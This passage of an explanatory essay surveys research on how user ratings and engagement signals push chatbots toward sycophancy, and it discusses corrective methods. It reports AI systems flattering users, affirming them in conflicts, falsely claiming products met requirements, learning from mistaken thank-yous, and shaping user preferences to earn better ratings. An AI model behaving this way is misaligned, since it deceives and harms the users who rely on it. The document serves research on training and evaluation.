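Severe risks to users' moral judgments and to their actions were both rarer than severe risks to their beliefs, but each still appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software development. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 conversations a day.

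Sharma and colleagues then classified a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a thumbs-up more often than the average rated conversation.

In some cases with signs of regret, users had sent a partner, a former partner or a relative a message that Claude wrote, then returned to the chat upset, writing things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition." Rated conversations in which users had acted against their values, or accepted a moral judgment that was not their own, got far fewer thumbs-ups than average. But those in which users had adopted a false belief got more thumbs-ups than average, and most users who had acted on such beliefs showed no regret.

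This fits the idea that people withdraw their approval only if they discover a mistake. But the low ratings are weaker evidence than they seem, because the classifier often identified these cases by the user's complaints, and people who complain seldom click thumbs-up. The study also misses anyone who regretted a message but never came back to say so, and any thumbs-up they left still counts as approval.

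The high ratings are limited evidence too, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something other than the risky part. It is also unknown how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. A lonely person who talks to Claude for two hours may be grateful for the company, and might have been just as grateful if Claude had disagreed with them. The pattern held across topics, so topic probably doesn't explain it. But the researchers did not follow users from one conversation to another, so the results don't show whether a few heavy users gave many of the thumbs-ups.

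A reward model does not necessarily favor the responses users seem to prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite risky responses and generated 32 responses to each. They then selected the best response to each prompt using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. This selection did not change the rate of risky responses much, so the model neither reproduced nor corrected for the preference for them in the raw user ratings.

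### Advice that people prefer

Randomized experiments can provide the comparison that the Claude ratings lack. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. One version affirmed the person's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other disapproved of them.

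People who talked to the affirming version were about 25 percent more convinced than the other group that they had been in the right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated the responses 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more willing to use the chatbot again. The effects on both judgments and intentions were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75 percent of those who had received disapproving advice apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had received affirmation.

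A company that compared the two versions in an A/B test would probably release the affirming one. But the study doesn't show whether users would come to regret the advice, because Cheng and colleagues did not ask participants again later. Someone who decides not to apologize may never change their mind, and may be right. Better evidence that the ratings were poorly informed is that participants often called the affirming responses "objective" or "fair," even though those responses were less likely to consider the other person's point of view.

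The experiments also had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from people disliking disapproval. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people discussed a personal situation with an affirming, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6 percent picked the affirming one. These people often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say their choice had given the most useful advice. A side-by-side vote would record only which chatbot they chose.

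However, people do not always want more flattery. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people a series of decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some of them talked to a chatbot before choosing. The ordinary version was clearly sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. But talking to it moved people away from their leanings on average, presumably because even one-sided advice included points they had not considered. It also made them more accurate in tasks with a correct answer.

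Participants found a second version, which Conlon and Schwardmann had instructed to be even more sycophantic, less useful and less enjoyable. There was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy over time, though one would expect such a trend if user feedback were steadily pushing companies in that direction.

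These results are compatible with the others if people want validation only up to a point. Conlon and Schwardmann added flattery to a chatbot that already flattered people, while Ibrahim and colleagues compared an affirming chatbot with one whose affirming language they had removed. People may also want more support when they discuss a quarrel than when they choose investments. The limit is hard to predict, since the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 had done well in A/B tests.

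None of the three studies suggests that frequent users are especially easy to please with flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that its effects did not depend significantly on how much people used AI. In one of Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, frequency of use did not affect how people rated the affirming chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than others did. Someone who uses AI once a week is not a heavy user, though, and people who spend hours a day with a chatbot may be different. Still, if a company stopped giving heavy users extra weight, everyone else's ratings would probably favor affirmation too.

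### Thanks for work that failed

Users can also approve of a failure because they have no way to see it. In *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), small language models worked as customer-service agents by day and trained each night on the conversations that seemed to have gone well. A separate model chose those conversations based on the customers' reactions. The customers, played by another AI system, could see the conversation but not the database that recorded whether the agent had done what they asked.

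One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights. The agent failed to do it, but the customer replied that everything was perfect, and the conversation became a training example. Over 30 days, 80 percent of the agents' training examples were failures of this kind.

Kongsilp tested two sizes of agent. The larger one's success rate fell from 25 to 2 percent on airline tasks and from 23 to 4 percent across all test tasks. For comparison, agents of the same size were trained only on conversations that had truly succeeded. They improved on airline tasks, from 28 to 35 percent, but their overall rate also fell, from 23 to 13 percent. The false successes therefore can't explain the whole decline across all tasks. With only three runs of each kind, the difference between 4 and 13 percent could be due to chance, but the difference on airline tasks is much clearer.

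The customers in this experiment were sincere, and the model usually interpreted their reactions correctly. Politeness caused a separate problem in an earlier experiment, where simulated shoppers knew whether the agent had bought the right product. Some thanked the agent warmly for trying, even though they left with nothing. When the model that interpreted reactions classified this as success, three of five agents learned from between one and three of these polite goodbyes and almost entirely stopped completing purchases after one night's training.

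Kongsilp then built a version that first checked whether the shopper had given a clear verdict on the result. On recorded reactions, it misclassified polite complaints and goodbyes as success 1 percent of the time, compared with 15.8 percent for the previous version. Interpreting reactions better can therefore prevent many of the errors caused by politeness, but it cannot recover information that the user never had.

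All of these customers were simulated, and real ones may be less polite or check more carefully. The agents were also very small by current standards and learned from only a few examples a night, so each bad example had a large effect. A commercial chatbot learns from far more feedback, so a few mistaken thank-yous would matter less. More feedback would not help with tasks where most users can't see the result, because most of it would be wrong in the same direction.

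### What people engage with and what they say they want

Social media companies faced a similar problem before chatbots existed. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports an audit of Twitter's feed from February 2023. The feed's algorithm selected tweets that it predicted people would engage with, for example by liking or replying. For about 800 users, the researchers collected the tweets the algorithm had selected and the most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, then asked the users about both sets.

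Of the political tweets the algorithm selected, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the recent ones. Hostility toward the other political side appeared in 46 percent of the political tweets it selected and 38 percent of the recent ones. Users said the political tweets the algorithm selected made them feel worse about their opponents, and they did not prefer those tweets to the recent ones.

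Across all topics, however, users slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm had selected. Engagement was therefore a reasonable guide to what they wanted in general but a poor one for politics, and a company that looked only at average satisfaction could have missed the problem. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if users' ratings were reliable for help with spreadsheets but not for advice about family arguments.

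Milli and colleagues also tried ranking tweets by what users said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people fewer tweets from the other political side. Someone who answers a survey question about a tweet they have just read is still reacting quickly, so the answer is not necessarily a considered judgment. The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. People often reply to a tweet because it infuriates them, whereas a thumbs-up at least expresses approval.

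### Two selves with one record

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) offer a formal model of impulsive use in which each user has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is in front of it, while the reflective self cares whether the time was well spent. The company sees what the user does but not which self was responsible.

A simplified version for chatbots shows the difficulty. Imagine that the first answer saves the user six minutes, later answers add nothing, and each answer takes a minute to read. After each one, the impulsive self sends another message with probability *p*. Otherwise the reflective self takes over and ends the chat. The average number of answers is then

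$$\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The table compares three chatbots of this kind with a tutor whose four answers each save the user three minutes. The tutor's user continues for good reasons and stops when the lesson is over.

| Invented example | Chance of an impulsive message | Average number of answers | Minutes saved minus minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and stops | 0% | 1 | +5 |
| Ends with a tempting question | 75% | 4 | +2 |
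| Ends with a more tempting question | 90% | 10 | −4 |
| Patient tutor | 0% | 4 | +8 |

A company that selected for long chats would choose the third chatbot, the only one that leaves the user worse off. It also could not use average length to tell the tutor from the chatbot with the mildly tempting question, although the tutor is worth four times as much.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to use the product at all, knowing that the impulsive self may take over. Users of the third chatbot would therefore be better off not using it, and a company that pushed too hard for engagement could lose them. If people really decide this way, continued use over months is better evidence of value than the length of a visit. But if someone opens a chatbot out of habit whenever they are bored, the impulsive self may be driving their return visits too. The link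 between hearts and retention at Meta is ambiguous for the same reason.

More engagement isn't always a bad sign in this model. When people are tempted by what they value, a company can safely follow their behavior. That may often be true of coding tools, since programmers rarely accept code for the momentary pleasure of it. It is less likely when someone is angry with their sister, because they may want agreement that they wouldn't value on reflection.

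### Why clicks cannot separate values from mistakes

With enough data, a company might hope to work out which self was acting. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone cannot settle this. They divide the explanation of a person's behavior into two parts: *R*, what the person wants, and *p*, the way they turn wants into actions, including all their mistakes. If π is the behavior that the company observes, then

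$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any *R* that the company proposes, some *p* will fit the data. If a user gives a thumbs-up to every flattering answer, they may want flattery and be rating accurately. They may want candor but get carried away each time, or they may not care and click out of habit. There is even an exactly opposite explanation for everything a person does:

$$p(R) = (-p)(-R)$$

Here −*R* reverses all of the person's wants, and −*p* means always doing the opposite of what one wants. Someone who hates flattery and acts this way would behave just like someone who loves flattery and acts sensibly.

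Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do with this kind of problem, doesn't work here. The theory that people want exactly what they choose, mistakes included, is about as simple as an explanation can be, and so is the theory that they want the opposite. The truth probably involves a long list of human biases and is more complicated than either.

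The same problem appears in an ordinary reward model. Let *v* be how much more a user values a flattering answer than a candid one on reflection, and let *b* be the extra pull of flattery in the moment. The chance that they choose the flattering answer might be

$$\sigma(v+b)$$

where σ is the function from the earlier loss formula, which turns any number into a probability. If users choose flattery 88 percent of the time, *v* + *b* is about 2. Perhaps *v* is 2 and *b* is 0, so they really do value it. Or *v* may be −1 and *b* may be 3, so they would prefer candor if they thought about it. A million more clicks would give a more precise estimate of the sum without revealing anything about the two parts.

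A larger or more capable reward model has the same limitation. It will get better at predicting clicks, including the ones people later regret. To learn reflective values, a developer has to add an assumption about which behavior deserves more trust, such as that the pull of flattery fades after a day. Under that assumption, if the company asked the same users again a day later and they chose flattery only 27 percent of the time, *v* would be about −1 and *b* about 3.

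Delayed ratings are useful only if that assumption is right. The ratings can't prove it, because people might just be in a gloomier mood the next day. Even when a user writes "I regret sending that," the statement is more behavior that the company has to interpret.

The task is still possible. People often work out what their friends want, and Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about how others think. If a traveler thanks a chatbot that failed to cancel their flight, anyone would assume the traveler didn't want to pay for it. Developers can build in assumptions this modest, but they should disclose them.

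### Objections to overriding users

If a company decides that users' ratings do not reflect what users really want, it has to replace them with something, and that could easily be its own opinion. A person who likes a blunt letter to their landlord may understand the risk. Companies also have their own interests. A company might find it convenient, for instance, to dismiss complaints about unnecessary refusals as impulsive, even though users have thought some of them through. Sharma and colleagues are concerned about users' ratings, but they also warn that an AI that replaces a user's values with its own may disempower that person, however good its intentions.

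This is a strong objection to companies answering on users' behalf. It is much weaker against asking users again after they have seen the result, because the users still make the judgment themselves.

Some people also still want warmth or validation after thinking about it. Caddy (2026), in *'I find it sycophantic, but it gives me dopamine hits'*, writes about people who love AI's constant praise. The person in the headline knows the praise is sycophantic and enjoys it anyway. They may not endorse it, since people can enjoy things they wish they didn't. But someone who was grieving could be glad years later that a chatbot had comforted them without correcting them.

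Deference can be reasonable too. Patients often let a doctor decide, and a busy person may be happy for a chatbot to write all their thank-you notes. Sharma and colleagues say that deference is not harmful in itself, and that the high ratings in their data could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

A company may be able to offer warmth without undeserved agreement. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the advice separately from its content. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on whether people thought they were in the right or wanted to repair the relationship, while affirmation strongly affected both. Warmth and agreement are harder to separate in training, since in the experiment described earlier, models that learned a warmer tone also became more sycophantic.

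The hardest objection is that reflection has no single endpoint. A tenant might be pleased with a firm letter to the landlord on Monday, regret it when the landlord ends the lease, and be glad of it again after finding a better apartment. The tenant might also reach a different conclusion after talking to a lawyer than after talking to a friend. And more thought does not always improve a judgment.

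Considered judgment is therefore not fixed, and a company could not measure it just by waiting long enough. Some judgments are still better informed than others. The traveler who has seen the bill knows more than the one who has just read the chatbot's reply, and nearly everyone would accept the rating given after the bill over the earlier one. The case for disregarding a click is strong when the user would call it a mistake once they knew the facts, but weak when the dispute is about how friendly a chatbot should sound.

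### Preferences that the system changes

A chatbot may partly shape even a user's well-informed later judgment. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people to see how they changed over time. Some discussed personal problems with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot in 12 sessions, and a control group had no chatbot.

After each session, people who used the affirming chatbot reported feeling better and found the conversation more helpful than the others did. They felt increasingly understood by it over the three weeks, although it had no memory of earlier sessions. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than people who used the neutral chatbot (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent about as much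 time with other people.

These effects are small, and the researchers had planned the satisfaction measure only as exploratory. But ratings collected after each session would not have shown the decline in satisfaction, and they would have come from people whose sense of where to go for advice was changing as they used the product.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the mathematics of reinforcement learning to cases like this, in which an AI can change what a person wants. For example, the amateur novelist from the first table might at first rate candid criticism 8 out of 10 and flattery 3. After a month of flattery, they come to like it and rate it 9.

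| Invented example | Candid all year | Flattering all year |
|---|---|---|
| Rating in the first month | 8 | 3 |
| Rating in each later month | 8 | 9 |
| Total over 12 months, by the novelist's ratings at the time | 96 | 102 |
| Total over 12 months, by the novelist's original standards | 96 | 36 |

A system that tried to maximize a year's ratings would flatter the novelist, because eleven slightly better months would outweigh one bad one. Nobody would have to program it to change people's preferences. A system that tried to maximize only the next month's ratings would be candid.

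Carroll and colleagues find that such a short horizon can reduce unwanted influence but is not a complete solution. It could fail, for example, when a chatbot is retrained repeatedly. If one version happened to flatter people for a month, the next would learn from users who had come to like flattery, even if neither version planned ahead.

Using the novelist's original standards would avoid this, but it would also rule out changes people are glad of. Someone learning to program may hate having a chatbot criticize their code at first and be grateful for it a year later. The chatbot has changed that person's preferences too, and by their original standards it has treated them badly all year.

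Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals for an AI that can influence preferences. Each either permits some influence that seems clearly wrong or is so cautious that the AI can do little good. Requiring both the earlier and the later self to approve, for example, would protect the novelist from flattery, but it would also stop the chatbot from criticizing the beginner's code.

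## Ways to correct the signal

The simplest way to stop a few people from dominating the ratings is to limit how many each person can contribute, as OpenAI did with prompts for InstructGPT.

### Caps and weights

In the invented chatbot from earlier, each of the ten heavy users gives about 80 ratings over 40 weeks, and each of the 90 light users gives about one. The heavy users prefer warm answers and the light users prefer plain ones. A cap changes the result as follows.

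| Most ratings kept from one person | Heavy users' share | Approval of warm answer | Approval of plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 90% | 76% | 52% |
| 10 | 53% | 61% | 59% |
| 5 | 36% | 54% | 63% |

A cap of ten ratings per person discards 700 of the 890 ratings and still leaves the warm answer slightly ahead. The company therefore has to set the cap based on how few ratings the typical user gives. It also needs the anonymous tag described earlier to link each person's ratings.

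Weighting keeps all the ratings but counts some more than others. The usual method, inverse-probability weighting, gives each rating a weight of one divided by the chance that it would end up in the data. Approval is then

$$\hat{a} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{1}{p_k}$$

where *s<sub>k</sub>* is 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and *p<sub>k</sub>* is the chance that the user would rate that response.

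Heavy users in the example rate 1 percent of responses and light users 0.5 percent, so their ratings get weights of 100 and 200. This corrects for heavy users' greater readiness to rate, but they still have more influence because they see more responses, and the warm answer wins by 73 to 54 percent. To count each person once, the company would weight each rating by 1 divided by the number of ratings it expects from that person. The plain answer then wins by 68 to 44 percent. The method works either way, so the company still has to decide whether heavy users should have more influence.

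Large weights make the result noisy. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), which uses the method to correct a test of AI reasoning, measures the cost with the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k w_k\right)^2}{\sum_k w_k^2}$$

The largest weight in that test was only about twice the average. In the invented chatbot, each light user's rating would weigh 80 times as much as a heavy user's. The 890 ratings would then be about as informative as 111 equally weighted ones, because the 90 from light users would carry nearly all the weight. The company could limit the largest weights to reduce the noise, but this would give some influence back to heavy users.

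### What weights cannot recover

Weighting can't correct for people who never rate, because their *p* is zero and they have no ratings to weight. Suppose 30 of the 90 light users never rate anything, and only 10 percent of them like the warm answer, compared with 40 percent of the other 60. Counting each person once, true approval across all users, heavy and light, is 35 percent. If the company uses the 60 who rate to represent all 90, its estimate is 44 percent, however many ratings it collects from them.

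Weighting also fails when people are more or less likely to rate an answer depending on whether they liked it. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, measured how large this error can be. They took about 10,000 chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, sorted them into 18 topics, and simulated which would get a thumbs rating. When only the topic affected the chance of a rating, weighting by topic came within 0.2 points of the true share of good answers. They then made dissatisfied users up to ten times as likely to rate as satisfied ones.

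| Method | Estimated share of good answers |
|---|---|
| True share | 62% |
| Simple average of the ratings | 26% |
| Weighted by topic | 38% |
| With added assumptions about who rates | 55% |

The ratings alone can't reveal this bias, because different levels of satisfaction can produce the same ratings. If 1,000 answers get 20 thumbs-ups and 20 thumbs-downs, users may have liked half the answers and rated 4 percent of those they liked and 4 percent of those they disliked. Or they may have liked 80 percent of the answers and been four times as likely to rate the ones they disliked.

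Morandi and Viswanathan got closer to the truth by assuming typical response rates for satisfied and dissatisfied users. They argue that a company can get these rates from its own feedback data, but it cannot work them out from counts of thumbs, for the reason above. Their assumptions also suited the simulation, since they assumed that satisfied users typically rate 7 percent of answers, the average they had built into it. Still, their estimates stayed within 13 points of the truth when they made the bias weaker or stronger.

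Weighting has had mixed results with implicit signals too. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* tested several corrections on three datasets with simulated feedback. The table gives the share of variation in true ratings that each reward model predicted.

| Dataset | No correction | Inverse-probability weights | Model of both approval and readiness to act |
|---|---|---|---|
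| HelpSteer | 12% | 6% | 31% |
| UltraFeedback | 15% | 15% | 52% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 55% | 59% | 79% |

The last method did best because it treats answers that got no feedback as a mixture of some that users liked and some they disliked. The proof that it is unbiased assumes that it estimates this mixture correctly, which a company could not check from clicks alone. A company could learn more by asking a random sample of users to rate answers they would normally have ignored, and although some would refuse, it would know how many.

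### Asking a representative group

A company can also recruit people to give feedback instead of waiting for users to click a thumbs-up button. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. The participants included samples that roughly matched the UK and US censuses by age, ethnicity and gender. About 16 percent of participants had never knowingly used a language model, so the panel included people whom a feedback button would miss.

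The researchers asked each person for six conversations, which prevented anyone from supplying most of the data. Participants scored replies from 1 to 100, so the ratings also recorded how strongly they preferred one reply to another, though people may use such a scale differently. The researchers paid participants £9 an hour for about 70 minutes each, or roughly £16,000 in total, which is a small sum for a company that runs a major chatbot.

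PRISM's panel had its own biases. Everyone spoke English and did paid tasks online, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. The researchers also limited replies to about 50 words and steered many conversations toward values and controversial topics. PRISM is therefore better evidence about how people disagree over values than about what they want from a coding assistant. Participants rated replies immediately, so a panel like this can correct for some users giving more feedback than others and still measure momentary approval.

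Companies have also asked the public what general rules AI models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. In 2025, OpenAI surveyed a similar number of people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec.

People who vote on a rule are not reacting to a reply that has just flattered them, but the qualities they ask for in general may differ from the ones they reward when choosing between replies. In PRISM, the qualities people called important beforehand correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a reply. The researchers suggest that the task's design may partly explain this.

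Cooper and Zafiroglu want companies to hold ongoing discussions with the public about what language models are for, not just collect preferences. They acknowledge that letting people deliberate over rules would not fundamentally change who holds power. The company would still decide which questions to ask and what to do with the answers.

### Rewarding agreement between groups

Another approach is to favor answers that opposed groups both accept. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the simplest version, from a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. It ranks each statement by its approval in the group that likes it least. In the invented chatbot example, the lowest group approval is 40 percent for the warm answer and 50 percent for the plain one, so the plain answer ranks higher. Once the company has enough ratings from each group, heavy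 users' share of the ratings doesn't affect the ranking. But the company has to choose the groups, and a very small one can block an answer that nearly everyone else prefers.

X's Community Notes works out people's viewpoints from how they rate. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict the rating that user *u* gives note *n* as

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

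Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, *i<sub>u</sub>* is how lenient the rater is, and *f<sub>u</sub>* and *f<sub>n</sub>* are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The note's score is *i<sub>n</sub>*, which is high when people like the note more than their viewpoints would predict. If only left-wing raters like a left-wing note, the match in viewpoint explains the ratings and the score stays low.

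In surveys, people with different politics found notes chosen this way helpful, more so than notes chosen for having a large majority of helpful votes. On Twitter, people who saw the chosen notes were less likely to reshare the posts the notes were attached to.

However, requiring agreement can suppress accurate information. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, cites a report that 74 percent of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. A chatbot trained this way might learn to avoid disputed facts.

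The method also accounts for only the divisions it measures. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X represents each viewpoint with a single number to avoid reading too much into limited data, though it expects to add more dimensions as the data grow. A disagreement between heavy and light users about warmth might have little to do with the political divide that this number mostly captures.

Heavy raters may also influence the scores. A note's score depends on where the middle of the viewpoint scale lies. The formula predicts the same ratings if every rater's viewpoint shifts by the same amount and the notes' scores change to compensate, so the fitting procedure has to set the middle. People who supply most of the ratings could pull it toward their own viewpoints.

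A chatbot company would have to adapt the method, because thousands of people can rate the same note but usually only one person sees a particular reply. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose training a reward model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a note, then rewarding a language model for notes with high predicted agreement. They have not tested the idea and warn that it could produce bland notes or persuasive but inaccurate ones.

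In a field test on X, *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) found that left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated AI-written notes more positively than human-written ones. But if both sides enjoy being told they are right, rewarding a chatbot for answers that appeal to both will encourage it to flatter them.

### Ratings after the outcome

A company that wants better-informed ratings can collect them after users know how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea with simulated shoppers. A shopper might need a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot could see which of three televisions had it. The shopper asked the chatbot questions, then bought a television or left.

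In ordinary training, the simulated shopper compared two chatbots' service as soon as the conversations ended. In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the shopper gave feedback only after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as the shopper discovering that the television was not 8K. The simulated outcome did not depend on what the chatbot had claimed, so raising false hopes did not earn the chatbot better feedback.

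The researchers made 10,000 comparisons for each kind of task and trained small Llama models on them. With immediate feedback, shoppers' satisfaction rose during training while the real value of their choices fell. In one example, the resulting chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution, while the chatbot trained with hindsight correctly said that none did.

Liang and colleagues then tested the two kinds of chatbot with 200 real people. Participants rated the service on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. The researchers scored each choice as −1 if the product failed the requirement and 0 if the person bought nothing. For a suitable product, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $625 for a suitable television when the cheapest one cost $500 would score 0.8.

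| Result with real people | Immediate feedback in training | Hindsight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate (returning the product) | 64% | 23% |

An A/B test that used only the first rating would have found the chatbots about equally good. This is the clearest evidence that later ratings can show a difference that immediate ratings don't, and that training on simulated outcomes can help real people.

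However, the task suited the method unusually well. The purchases were imaginary, the chatbots' replies were prewritten, and participants learned a plain fact about the product. Someone who asks whether to confront a friend may never get such a clear answer, and a simulated friend would react as the company's model predicted. The training also did little to reduce sycophancy in general. On one benchmark, where lower is better, the original model scored 0.685, the model trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667.

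In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues tried collecting later ratings in daily life. Eight people installed a browser extension that prompted them to rate conversations with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about topics like travel, shopping and homework. When a related email arrived, such as a booking confirmation, the extension showed them the conversation again and prompted them for new ratings.

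Over two weeks, the extension captured 182 conversations, and people rated 71 of them twice, an average of 44 hours apart. Trust ratings changed in 40 cases, falling in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT described, then learned that the employer had repealed it. Another raised their ratings after reading several papers on the subject.

This is weak evidence that trust generally falls. Of the five qualities tested, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and testing five makes one such result fairly likely by chance. An email doesn't prove that the person acted on the advice or learned how it turned out. The repeated questions may also have changed people's judgments, since one participant said the surveys had made them more aware of how readily the chatbot agreed with them.

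The study suggests that a company could collect such ratings, but unequal participation would again be a problem. People gave second ratings for only 39 percent of the conversations, and those who answer a survey two days later may differ from those who don't. A company could invite a random sample of users, limit each person to a few surveys, and weight the answers by the chance of a response. Gebreegziabher and colleagues did not train a model on their ratings, so it is still unclear how well this would work.

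### Why return visits are a doubtful substitute

Return visits are much easier to collect than delayed ratings, and they happen after the user has had time to judge the product. But people's desire for a product can grow even as they enjoy it less, so a return visit doesn't necessarily mean the user is satisfied.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity so that some versions sought a relationship, using humor, simulated emotion and personal disclosures, while others avoided one. People found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth.

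People who used the relationship-seeking versions nevertheless became sadder about ending their conversations, and their sadness grew faster than that of the other participants. After four weeks, they were also more interested in seeking AI companionship in the future. The relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health. About 23 percent of all participants in the study came to want the chatbot more while liking it less.

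If those people came back more often, a retention test would count that as a success. Wanting and liking rose together for another 45 percent, and their return visits would look the same in the test. Because Kirk and colleagues fixed the schedule of conversations, they measured wanting mainly by how sad people said they were when a conversation ended, not by whether they chose to come back.

Social media companies have had similar difficulties. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on a workshop of industry and academic experts, found strong evidence that ranking posts by predicted engagement increases retention. But changes in ranking seldom had large effects on satisfaction or well-being. Retention rose further when companies also asked users which posts they wanted to see. Companies can therefore have a commercial reason to ask users what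 they value, although higher retention doesn't show that users are better off.

### Pushing less hard on user approval

A company can limit the damage from a flawed signal by giving users' approval a small weight in the reward, as Meta did in its milder test with hearts. But if the company trains repeatedly, a small weight may only slow the damage.

Suppose user approval scores a flattering answer 0.3 higher than a plain one and has a weight of 0.1, while the main reward scores both equally. Under the earlier formula for reinforcement learning, with β = 10, one round of training raises the share of flattering answers from 50 to 57 percent. If each round starts from the previous model, eight rounds raise it to 92 percent. A main reward that scored the plain answer 0.04 higher would prevent this. A small weight therefore works best when another part of the reward reliably penalizes flattery.

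Using ratings only to filter training examples can also change a model a lot. Suppose a model flatters the user in 10 percent of its drafts, and a reward model always scores those drafts higher than the others. If the company keeps the highest-scoring of eight drafts for each prompt, 57 percent of the examples it keeps will be flattering. If the model learns to flatter that often, almost all the examples kept in the next round will be flattering.

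The company could instead use ratings only to discard drafts that users would probably dislike. If plain and flattering drafts both passed, the model would learn from about the same mixture as before the filtering. Using complaints only to find failures gives users less influence over tone but still lets them report problems the company had missed.

### Standards and release tests

A written standard lets a company judge a model by something other than users' approval. But OpenAI's April 2025 update showed that a standard also needs a test that can block a release, and OpenAI has since promised such a test.

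Such a test can miss rare failures. In the Claude study described earlier, about 0.076 percent of conversations carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain no such case 47 percent of the time. Testers can find failures much faster by using prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, but this doesn't show how common the failures are in ordinary use. Testers also need to vary the user's history, because of the targeting described earlier.

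The evidence on whether models have become less sycophantic is mixed. OpenAI measured a large improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models in 2026 and found no clear trend. Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 on relationship-seeking, a related behavior, and found that it rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale.

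These findings are compatible, because a model can become friendlier without agreeing with people more often. But GPT-5 and the models that Kirk and colleagues tested date from 2025 or earlier, so those results are weak evidence about the models people use now. A low score on a company's own test is also less convincing if the company trained the model on similar prompts.

### Personalization

A company could avoid much of the conflict over a default tone by giving each person the style they prefer, so that heavy users' taste would no longer affect anyone else. In the invented chatbot example, if heavy users got warm answers and light users got plain ones, average approval would be 71 percent with each person counted once, compared with 68 percent if everyone got plain answers.

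Learning each person's taste from their ratings would work worst for light users. Someone who rates one response every 40 weeks provides almost no data, so they would still get a default based largely on other people. Users could instead choose a setting themselves, which requires no ratings. But *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* found that people often leave such controls alone. When people do use them, their choices match other measures of quality well.

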